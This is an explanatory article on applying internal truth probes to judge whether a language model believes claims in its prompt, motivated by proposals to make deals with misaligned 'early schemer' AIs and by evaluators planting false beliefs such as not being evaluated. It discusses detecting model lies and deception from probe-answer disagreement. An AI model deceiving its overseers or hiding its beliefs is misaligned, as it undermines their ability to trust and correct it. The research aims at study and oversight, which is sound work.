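# Using internal truth probes to read whether a language model represents a claim in its prompt as true

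## What a truth probe is and how it is applied to a claim in a prompt

A truth probe is a simple classifier that scores a statement as true or false based on a language model's internal activity as the model processes the statement. Researchers build these probes from sentences known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and several groups have found that a single direction in the model's internal space separates the true sentences from the false ones. The score might show what a model represents as true even when its answers do not. Most of this research concerns facts that the model could have learned in training. A newer and smaller body of work concerns context claims, which are statements in the model's prompt that come from a user, a developer or a document.

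Suppose a developer writes in the prompt, "If you report a flaw in your training, we will give $10,000 to a charity you choose." This promise is an unverifiable claim because the model's training data hold no record of a payment that has not happened, and nothing else in the prompt settles whether the developer means it. The question is whether a probe's score on the promise reveals the model's credence, which is its degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that the developer will pay.

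Interest in sentences of this kind comes largely from proposals to trade with AI systems. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explores paying AI systems to help against more dangerous successors. The systems it considers have different goals from their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Such a system would be unsure whether the humans will keep their promises, so they would have to offer it better terms to offset the risk. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* largely agrees that the lack of credible promises is a key obstacle, but treats the problem as more tractable than earlier work did.

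A model would have good reasons to doubt the promise above. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) lists several: developers have in one way or another selected everything the model has seen, a deployed model cannot tell a company's representative from a customer posing as one, and no law forbids defrauding it. Developers also routinely test models in invented scenarios. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes a similar case, in which an AI system is offered payment for evidence of its own misalignment and may suspect that the offer is an experiment and the money will never come. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* compares the situation to the boy who cried wolf.

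Forethought's remedy includes "honesty tags", which mark text in which a company promises not to deceive its models, and it suggests asking models questions to check that they understand the policy. A model could answer those questions perfectly and still doubt the offer, so probing its internal state would add useful information. Probes can also serve the opposite purpose, when evaluators want a model to believe a falsehood, such as that it is not under evaluation. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes training models to accept whatever a special tag in the prompt contains. These evaluators also need to know whether the model believes the claim or is only acting as if it does.

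### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a promise of twenty tokens yields 640 activations. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model therefore can't represent a whole sentence before its last token, which is why Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, read the activation there, as most earlier researchers did.

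Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, located the relevant activations by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request to label it TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto, where the sentence is true. Replacements in three places shifted the answer towards TRUE: over the city's name, over the end of the sentence and its full stop, and over the last token of the prompt, where the activation already encodes the word that the model is about to output. Marks and Tegmark took the activations over the end of the sentence and its full stop to store a summary of whether the sentence is true, and fitted their probes there. The full stop worked better than the last word, because activations over the last word sometimes clustered by the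 word itself (all the sentences ending in "China", for example), whether or not the sentences were true.

### Fitting a direction

To build a probe, a researcher collects true and false statements, runs each through the model, records the activation at the chosen token and layer, and looks for a direction that separates the two groups. *The Geometry of Truth* uses statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. Marks and Tegmark limited "truth" to the factuality of simple, uncontroversial statements, and explicitly excluded correct answers to questions, dishonest expressions of opinion and compliance with instructions. The developer's promise is conditional, concerns the future and depends on the speaker's good faith, so scoring it means applying the probe to a statement very different from those used to build it.

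Their simplest method, the mass-mean probe, takes the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the mean of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result, θ, is the truth direction. To score a new statement with activation x, the researcher first centres x by subtracting the overall mean of the data, then takes the dot product with θ and passes it through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

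p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model's activations have two entries. Three true sentences give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), with mean (4, 2). Three false ones give (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1), with mean (1, 1). The truth direction is θ = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1), and the overall mean is (2.5, 1.5). If the promise gives the activation (2.7, 1.9), subtracting the overall mean leaves (0.2, 0.4). The dot product with θ is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73.

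It would be a mistake to take 0.73 as a credence of 73%. Record the same activations in units half as large, so that every entry doubles. The direction doubles and so does the centred activation, the dot product rises from 1 to 4, and the score jumps to 0.98, though nothing in the model has changed. A steadier scale puts the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1:

| Item | Activation | Centred | Dot product with θ | Position on the 0-to-1 scale |
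|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average false statement | (1, 1) | (−1.5, −0.5) | −5 | 0 |
| Average true statement | (4, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 | 1 |
| The promise | (2.7, 1.9) | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0.6 |

The position of 0.6 stays the same when the units change. If a sentence scores 0.4 without the promise in the prompt and 0.6 with it, the calibrated lift is the difference, 0.2. A score of 0.6 on this scale is still a position between two averages. The scale's construction does not guarantee that scores rise with the model's confidence, and whether any such score could count as belief depends on further, philosophical conditions.

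Logistic regression is the most common alternative. It uses the same form, σ(w · x), but finds the weights w by minimising the error in predicting the labels. Its output is easier to interpret than the mass-mean score because it estimates the chance that a statement is labelled "true", though only for statements drawn from a collection like the researcher's training set. Marks and Tegmark also showed that if another feature varies in the data and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature.

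They tested the difference by adding each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and checking whether the model then labelled them TRUE. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the false statement TRUE as confidently as it would a true one, the mass-mean direction fitted on city sentences and their negations scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B, and the logistic direction scored 0.33. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 0.81 and 0.61. The two kinds of probe sorted the statements about equally well, so high accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses a probe's direction.

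Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without using truth labels. It takes pairs of opposite statements and looks for a direction that gives the two statements in each pair scores that are far apart and sum to about 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The researcher must still decide which end of the direction means "true".

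Negation caused the best-known failure of the early probes. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations in 2023, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that these failed on statements containing "not". To fix this, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that true and false statements separate within a plane. One direction in the plane tracks truth in general, and a second tracks it with a sign that flips when the sentence is negated. A probe fitted only on affirmative sentences mixes the two. Their method estimates both directions and accounts for the flip when classifying. According to the paper's summary, it detected lies the model itself told with 95% accuracy, against 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. The correction matters for promises because many are negative ("we will not retrain you for reporting this").

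Poulis and colleagues later narrowed the claim by tracing the two directions through every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. The plane therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing that a probe at a later layer can largely avoid.

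These early papers are now mainly of historical interest. They tested models such as LLaMA-2 on one-line facts and established that the directions exist. Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better in larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, probes fitted on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish translations. They also fitted probes on plausible but non-factual text to rule out likelihood alone as the explanation.

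*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason a model might develop a truth direction. It reproduced such a direction in a one-layer toy model. The training data grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so telling them apart helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and learned to separate true from false linearly only after longer training. If real models acquire the direction this way, it may partly encode whether the surrounding text is reliable. A formal, well-written promise of payment in a prompt could then resemble reliable text whatever the model's credence in the payment.

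Another way to read a model's internal activations is a "Jacobian lens", a fitted linear map that translates middle-layer activations into words from the model's vocabulary. Sutradhar and Roger use it to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appear while the model answers. This method needs no labelled statements, but it detects doubt only when it appears as those words.

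### Reading a claim inside a prompt

The obvious place to apply a probe to a bare sentence is the full stop. In a prompt, instructions, small talk or a question may follow the claim, so the researcher has to choose where to apply the probe. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in which an assistant states a truth or a falsehood. Probes fitted on the bare statements worked quite well when the falsehood came last. When more conversation followed the falsehood and the probes still read the final token, they did very poorly, as did probes fitted on the short conversations.

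Ichmoukhamedov and Martens greatly improved the results by ending every conversation with a fixed phrase that asked the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. A control phrase that asked for a count of letters also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from every prompt ending in the same words. Asking for a verdict makes credence harder to measure, however, because it changes what the model is doing, and Marks and Tegmark found that the last token of a question encodes the coming answer. A high score after "Is the developer's offer real?" might show only that the model is about to output "yes". Reading the activation at the full stop that ends the promise avoids this problem, but that activation cannot reflect anything later in the prompt, including a line revealing that the offer isn't real.

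Adding an instruction to a prompt can change the direction that a truth probe finds. Poulis and colleagues fitted one set of probes on plain statements and another on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?". For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost perpendicular in some layers, while probes fitted under differently worded instructions had closely aligned directions. A probe fitted on bare statements may therefore use the wrong direction when applied to a prompt that calls for judgement.

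It also matters whose turn contains the sentence. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens put the true or false statement in the assistant's turn, and the lie-detection scenarios in *Truth is Universal* concern falsehoods that the model generates. A developer's promise, however, appears in the developer's turn. One can apply the probe there, or put a consequence of the promise, such as "The charity will receive $10,000", in the assistant's turn and apply it to that. The reading in the assistant's turn may reflect what an assistant is expected to affirm, while the one in the developer's turn may reflect only that somebody has asserted the sentence. A probe's accuracy in one position is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy in the other.

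No single layer works for every claim. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes for simple facts became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while arithmetic and counting became readable only much later. A probe that does well on affirmative sentences in early layers can still fail on negated ones. One probe fitted on affirmative sentences about cities scored almost perfectly on such sentences from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 it ranked the negated versions almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Judging the promise requires neither simple recall nor arithmetic, and nobody can predict which layer would show the result, so it is safer to report every layer than to pick one.

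The same study gives a reason to expect that probes will have trouble with promises. Its probes did poorly when truth depended on intermediate results. A probe fitted on sentences about two cities fell to an AUROC of 0.57 on sentences that required counting across five. A probe fitted on the five-city sentences reached 0.82, so the model's activations contained information that the first probe missed. Judging a promise also means combining several considerations, such as who is speaking, what they gain by lying, and whether the scene looks like a test. A middling score on the promise could therefore come from a probe that failed to transfer, even if the model clearly represents the promise as true or false.

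The researcher must therefore choose between a frozen probe, which is fitted once and applied unchanged, and one refitted in each new context. A frozen probe measures the same direction throughout, so scores before and after the promise are comparable, but if the model's own truth direction rotates, the scores shift for reasons unconnected with belief. Refitting follows the rotation but requires labelled statements inside the new context, and those labels can presuppose an answer. If the researcher labels as true everything the developer asserts, the new probe may learn to detect whether the developer asserted a statement.

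The remaining difficulty is calibration, which is perhaps the most practical one when judging a single promise. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each conversational format and each topic, because the boundary between true and false was likely to shift with the prompt. They point out that a probe built this way cannot judge a lone example, because one sentence doesn't provide an average to subtract. The problem doesn't show up in AUROC, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged.

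In the toy model, suppose that known falsehoods average −1 and known truths average 9 when they appear in the developer's prompt, instead of the earlier −5 and 5. The promise's dot product of 1 is now 0.2 on the calibrated scale, down from 0.6. The natural way to measure these new averages is to put known truths and falsehoods in the same position as the promise, in similar wording. The calibration is only reliable to the extent that a sentence like "The city of Paris is in France" is comparable to one about a future donation.

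### Behaviour to set beside the reading

Many things can shift a probe's score, so researchers compare it with the model's behavior. The easiest check is to ask the model directly, for example, "If you report a flaw, will the charity get the money?" Sutradhar and Roger count a response towards their "belief rate" only if it acts on the prompted fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt as its source. Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions before any special training. When it did go along with a fact, it almost always gave the source. Their criterion suits attempts to make a claim pass for background knowledge but is a poor fit for promises, because a model that fully trusted the developer could still reasonably answer "because you told me so".

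Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used harder tests, both on claims given in a prompt and on claims trained into the model. To see whether a model defends a claim under challenge, they told it to answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumes the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. In Sutradhar and Roger's shorter version, the user asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative sources disagree. If a model stands firm on a claim about baking temperatures, one of the subjects Slocum and colleagues used, that is good evidence of a settled belief. Standing firm on the promise is weaker evidence, because a sensible reader who can't check it ought to lose some confidence when challenged.

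Whether a model uses a claim in later reasoning is better evidence of belief than whether it repeats the claim. Slocum and colleagues gave a model the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. These requests need not mention the claim. A similar test for the promise would be to ask the model to draft the charity's budget for next year and check whether it includes the $10,000. But a model can use a claim in this way without believing it. Models with a persuasive system prompt used the claims widely in such tasks and then often abandoned them in debate.

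Giving a model a choice with stakes comes closest to the situation that motivates the research. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at the AI company Anthropic, let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. When they offered a deal, the model took it more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate the money. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to bring its objection directly to Fish. A model may accept an offer simply because it wants to object, so acceptance alone is weak evidence that it expected the payment. A better test would leave the model worse off for accepting if the promise were broken, and would vary only how trustworthy the promise looks.

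## What a probe reading must show to count as belief

Suppose a truth probe gives the developer's $10,000 promise a high reading. This may mean the model represents it as true that the charity will get the money, but at least four other things could produce the same reading. The text may be plausible, meaning its wording is likely given what precedes it. The probe may be detecting that somebody has asserted the sentence, or that the speaker believes it. It may also be detecting the answer expected of an assistant, which usually goes along with what a developer states.

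### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

If the reading tracks credence, it should fall when the prompt gives reasons to distrust the developer, even if the promise is worded the same. The reasons must come before the promise if the probe reads the full stop at the end of it. A reading that tracks plausibility should instead fall when a researcher rewrites the promise in clumsy but clear English. It should also be high for a stock line from a fraudulent email, such as "You have won our grand prize", which is predictable but which few readers believe.

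To test whether a probe reading tracks assertion, the developer can state something obviously false, such as "The city of Paris is in Japan". The model's credence in that sentence should barely change, while a reading that tracks assertion should rise. To test whether the reading tracks the expected answer, a researcher can tell the model to respond as if the offer were fake, without changing the evidence about the offer.

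The speaker's belief is the hardest to separate from the model's own credence, because evidence that the developer is lying lowers both. The two differ when the speaker is sincere but wrong, as when a junior employee makes the promise in good faith after an earlier document in the prompt has shown that the company cancelled its donations.

| What a high reading could track | Change to the prompt | Prediction if this explanation is right | Contrasting prediction |
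|---|---|---|---|
| The model's credence in the payment | Earlier text shows that the developer broke similar promises; the wording stays the same | The reading falls | Little change if it tracks plausibility or assertion |
| Textual plausibility | Clumsier wording with the same meaning | The reading falls | Little change if it tracks credence |
| The fact that somebody asserted the sentence | The developer states an obvious falsehood | The reading on the falsehood rises | It stays low if it tracks credence |
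| The speaker's belief | The speaker is sincere, but an earlier document shows that the company cancelled the payment | The reading stays high | It falls if it tracks credence |
| The answer expected of the model | An instruction to respond as if the offer were fake | The reading falls | Little change if it tracks credence |

These tests are imperfect because clumsy wording can be a sign of a scam, and an instruction to treat an offer as fake may hint that it is. Several of the five could also contribute to one reading, so measuring how far each change moves the reading is more useful than trying to pick one of them.

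There is direct evidence that models represent what other people believe. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) fitted linear probes to individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Most heads did no better than a baseline at predicting what a story's protagonist believed, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* tested three open models by swapping the internal value behind a believed answer into a question about reality, and the reverse. The swaps moved the result 87 to 95% of the way to the swapped-in answer. The same internal slot seems to hold both kinds of value, while a separate mechanism selects the one needed to answer the question. If a truth probe reads that slot, a high reading on the promise may not reveal whose belief it is.

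*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) found that probes for a model's representations of other people's beliefs can also become less accurate after changes to the prompt that preserve its meaning. A drop after rewording is therefore weaker evidence that a reading tracks plausibility than the table suggests, because a reading that tracked the speaker's belief might drop too.

### Objections to the early probes

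Researchers first ran into this kind of ambiguity with plain facts. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were small neural networks, for LLaMA 30b. A probe trained on other subjects and reading the last layer correctly classified 82.6% of a set of scientific statements. Its accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Even after they added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements was only 53 to 60%, depending on the layer.

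Contrast-consistent search, the method that uses pairs of opposite statements instead of labels, did no better. Its accuracy ranged from 50 to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". The training objective explains how this could happen. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the scores for a statement and its negation, training minimises the average of

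L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises scores that do not sum to 1, and the second penalises indecision. Nothing in the formula mentions truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann show that adding more rules of probability would not fix this. Take any property P that a sentence x might have, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

The probability that x is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1, so a probe could detect "true and commonly believed" and still look coherent. The problem is worse for promises. A probe that gives 1 to whatever the developer asserted and 0 to its negation makes both terms of L zero, although its scores carry no information about whether the developer will pay.

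The second term also means the probe's output can't be read as a credence. If the probe gives the promise 0.6 and its negation 0.4, the loss is 0.4², or 0.16. With scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty even when the model is unsure.

To label sentences reliably, researchers must choose settled, uncontroversial ones, and many other properties coincide with truth on those sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include "true or asserted in textbooks", "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "believed by person X". A probe could detect any of these instead of truth and still do well in testing. An unsettled claim in a prompt can have some of these properties and not others, and researchers have no labels for such claims to check which property the probe detects.

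Later work has largely fixed the failure on negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that capable models have consistent truth directions, and that probes trained only on simple statements generalize well to logical transformations, question answering and statements whose truth depends on a context. This makes probes more promising for claims that the rest of a prompt confirms or contradicts. The problem of coinciding properties remains, because the answer an assistant is expected to give is normally the correct one, so a probe could be detecting either.

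Other critics deny that a language model could have beliefs at all. Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only predicts sequences and has no notion of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that these critics confuse a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make money, and tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. Since some environments favour accurate beliefs and others do not, Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question.

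The reply seems right, but it supports the rival explanations equally well. To predict how a story continues after a villain makes a promise, it helps to represent whether he will keep it, what he said, and what his victim believes.

### Four conditions for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

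Accuracy requires a representation to match the facts on statements the model should know and the researcher can label. Nobody can yet label a promise about next month as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper suggests using a probability as the label instead. If the prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, the researcher labels "The ball drawn is purple" 0.4. A developer could make an offer depend on the same draw, which would fix the right credence for anyone who trusts the developer. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest testing probes on statements no model could know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A probe that reads such a statement confidently is measuring something other than well-founded credence.

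They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test and true beliefs better explain a model's success. They note, though, that whoever controls a prompt could trick a model into terrible beliefs. For promises, reasonableness seems the better standard. A model with convincing evidence of the developer's good faith should expect the promised payment, even if the developer later fails to pay.

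Coherence requires the readings to respect logic and to stay about the same when a claim is reworded. "The charity will receive $10,000" and "The charity will not receive $10,000" should get opposite readings. The claim that the charity will get the money and that the model will escape retraining should never get a higher reading than either half alone. A probe that tracks whether a claim was asserted can pass the negation test, so it helps to also test consequences that nobody has stated, such as "The charity will have more to spend next year".

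Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A frozen probe fitted on statements about cities would also have to work on statements about promises. Poulis and colleagues found that an instruction can change the truth direction, which counts against a frozen probe meeting this requirement. However, Herrmann and Levinstein would also accept a more elaborate method that works across many subjects, even if it reads different sentences at different layers. A probe refitted for each prompt could also qualify, provided researchers fix the refitting rule in advance and do not use the speaker's assertions as labels.

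The last condition, use, requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier illustrated the need for this condition with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can forecast the market very well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed forecasts or invest based on them. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate information that the model doesn't use in its own processing.

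Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe reads by steering the model, which means adding a direction to its activations, as Marks and Tegmark did. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model should recommend an umbrella for the rain, but pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity might make it recommend a newspaper instead. For the promise, if steering made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the developer will pay, that would be poor evidence, because the direction might control only the expected answer. A better test would let the model choose between a small donation already made and the larger promised one. Even then, a model that did not care about the charity might choose the same option whatever it believed.

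A representation could meet all four conditions and still encode the answer expected of an honest assistant rather than the model's credence. On ordinary factual questions, the expected answer is the true one, so a representation of it could be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model would use it constantly. The conditions rule out many bad probes, but separating credence from the expected answer also requires the changes in the table.

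Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four conditions. They fitted linear probes, with controls, to single attention heads and to the residual stream, the main activation passed from layer to layer. Large models did well on the accuracy condition, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Training on diverse data produced directions that stayed consistent across subjects. They measured coherence with calibrated probes and by applying probes to other datasets, and found it only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a belief if it plays a belief's basic role.

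This is the best evidence so far that some probes find something belief-like. The moderate coherence is a concern for promises, because a researcher who cannot label a promise true or false has to rely heavily on whether related readings are consistent. The result on uniformity also suggests fitting probes on varied material rather than on city facts alone.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change within a prompt, which is the central issue for context claims. The usual standard is Bayes' rule. What the model learns from the promise is that the developer made it, so its credence should become

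P(pay | promise) = P(promise | pay) × P(pay) / P(promise)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a credence of 0.2 that the charity will be paid. An honest developer promises payment in 90% of the cases where it will follow and 10% of the cases where it won't, so the promise raises the credence to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. If a dishonest developer makes the promise 90% of the time in both cases, the credence stays at 0.2. A reading that tracks assertion would rise equally for both developers, so no rise for the dishonest one would suggest that the probe tracks credence, not that it has failed.

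### Whether models have credences

All of this assumes that a model has degrees of confidence, or credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, and that models may plausibly have them, but that the evidence is inconclusive. In their view, probes do not settle whether models have credences. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, a probe could predict truth from them. A belief-like representation might also record only true or false, with no degrees in between.

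Mistaking desire for belief is a serious risk when probing promises, because developers promise things they expect the model to want. A threat from the same developer would help separate the two. If the model believes a threat to retrain it, the probe reading should be high even if the model doesn't want to be retrained.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more optimistic about some models. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Training on text alone selects internal states for predicting text, whether or not what they represent is true, so it does not produce beliefs in this sense. Beliefs can come from perception, from data chosen for being true, or from training that rewards truthfulness. They concede that the argument is weaker for human feedback, which rewards what the raters believe to be true. A model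 trained this way might therefore have learned to represent whether a human would accept a promise as true, rather than whether it is true.

They also define a model's credence in a proposition p without any probe. Ask "Is it the case that p?", then add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, as(p), and all the ways to dissent, ds(p):

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked about the promise and gives a probability of 0.5 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.3 to all other answers. Its credence, which excludes those other answers, is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. But if the model can't check the claim, much of the 0.3 may go to answers like "perhaps" or "I can't verify that", which are the most sensible ones available.

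Keeling and Street reject a formula of the same form because "unsure" and "probably" express attitudes to the proposition as much as "yes" does. They add that different wordings of the same question produce different probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged answers so that they can ask separately whether a model's hedging matches its credence. This reason is fair in general, but leaving them out makes the formula a poor measure for unverifiable claims. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also fails for models that can lie.

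Another option is to count how often the model gives each answer, but the frequencies depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A model that can answer only "yes" or "no" and says "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 will say it 88% of the time at 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from the full distribution, though they see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should match credences. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that even when models answer a factual question with perfect consistency, their answers can break down under mild interference from the context. Consistent answers about a promise may be just as easy to disrupt.

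Economists can use bets to measure what people believe. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for models, which cannot receive money and may not care about it. Offering donations to a charity partly solves this problem, but the developer would have to promise to settle the bet, so a model that distrusts the developer would distrust the bet too. Its bets would then depend on its trust in the developer as well as its belief in the claim, which is a good reason to look inside the model.

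Hofweber and colleagues also think it is unclear what counts as evidence for a language model, and they conclude that rules for updating beliefs do not yet apply to current models. If so, a model that ignored a developer's record of broken promises would not be irrational. Even then, the developer could make a deal knowing only that some internal quantity responds to evidence about the payment and guides the model's choices. Experiments can test for this without settling whether the quantity is a credence.

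### A logical limit on truth probes

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can capture truth in general, whatever the model. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski and starts with the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe scores it FALSE, and if it is false, the probe scores it TRUE, so the probe is wrong either way. Therefore, no probe can be right about every sentence in a language that can describe the probe.

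Jansma tried this on the model Qwen3.5-4B. A simple probe trained on 120 sentences classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, but its scores on the paradoxical sentences were erratic. The probe accurately scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone did not cause the erratic scores.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps a little. "This sentence is not true" can consistently get a score of 0.5, because its score x must equal 1 − x. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" brings the paradox back, because a score below 0.5 makes the sentence true and any other score makes it false.

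The argument rules out a universal truth probe but has little bearing on ordinary claims in a prompt. The developer's promise does not mention a probe, and a method that fails on contrived sentences can still work on promises. The argument is also about truth, while the aim here is to measure credence. If a model has a credence of 0.5 in a paradoxical sentence, a probe that outputs 0.5 has measured it correctly, whatever the sentence's truth value.

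A practical version of the paradox could still arise if a developer pays if and only if a truth probe gives the promise "We will pay" a low score. A high score then makes the promise false and a low score makes it true, so the probe is wrong either way. Developers can avoid this by not making payment depend on the probe's reading of the promise itself.

### When the reading and the answer disagree

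A model might say that the charity will get the money while the probe gives the promise a low or middling reading. Lying is only one possible explanation. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) describe two others in *Cognitive Dissonance*. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe's reading is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's answers are more accurate on others. The paper uses "deception", in quotation marks, only for cases where the model's answer and the probe's reading are both high-confidence and only the probe is right. Even this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for the model to believe one thing and say another.

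They tested two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-no questions taken from web searches, science exam questions, and a set of true and false assertions. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all three sets. For GPT-J, the gap was under one percentage point on the web questions (62.5% against 61.8%) and about 21 points on the assertions (71.0% against 50.4%). Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Only the assertions produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probes also made many errors there.

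Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. Answers to which a probe gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. The probes were also trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on the exam questions and 4.0 on the assertions, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the web questions. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities, with the weight chosen on separate examples, beat the probe alone in four of six cases. On the exam questions, it raised accuracy for GPT-J from 88.6% to 90.5%. The models' answers therefore contained some information that the linear probe did not capture.

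These models are far weaker than current ones and much less capable of deliberate deception, so the proportions are out of date, but the categories are still useful for promises. A confident "yes" from the model with a probe reading near the middle is more like confabulation, or a probe that has failed to transfer, than a lie. A researcher would have reason to suspect a lie only if the model's answer was confident, the probe reading was confidently the opposite, and the probe was known to be well calibrated on claims of that kind. One way to check the calibration is to use promises that depend on a draw from an urn, because the researcher can set the chance of payment.

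## Experiments that place a premise before a statement

A probe reading that tracks credence should depend on earlier sentences in the prompt that are relevant to the statement, but not on irrelevant ones. For example, a remark about the office's new carpets should barely change the reading on "The charity will receive $10,000". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, looked for this pattern in ordinary statements. They call the earlier sentence the "premise" and the probed statement the "hypothesis".

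The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so newer models may behave differently.

### Known facts and unseen pictures

One set of prompts, from the EntailmentBank dataset, covers school science. For example, the question might be when New York has its shortest period of daylight, with December and June as the options. The premise is that December falls in New York's winter, and the hypothesis is that a particular option is the correct answer. The premise supports the hypothesis if the option is December and contradicts it if the option is June. A model may well have learned the premise in training.

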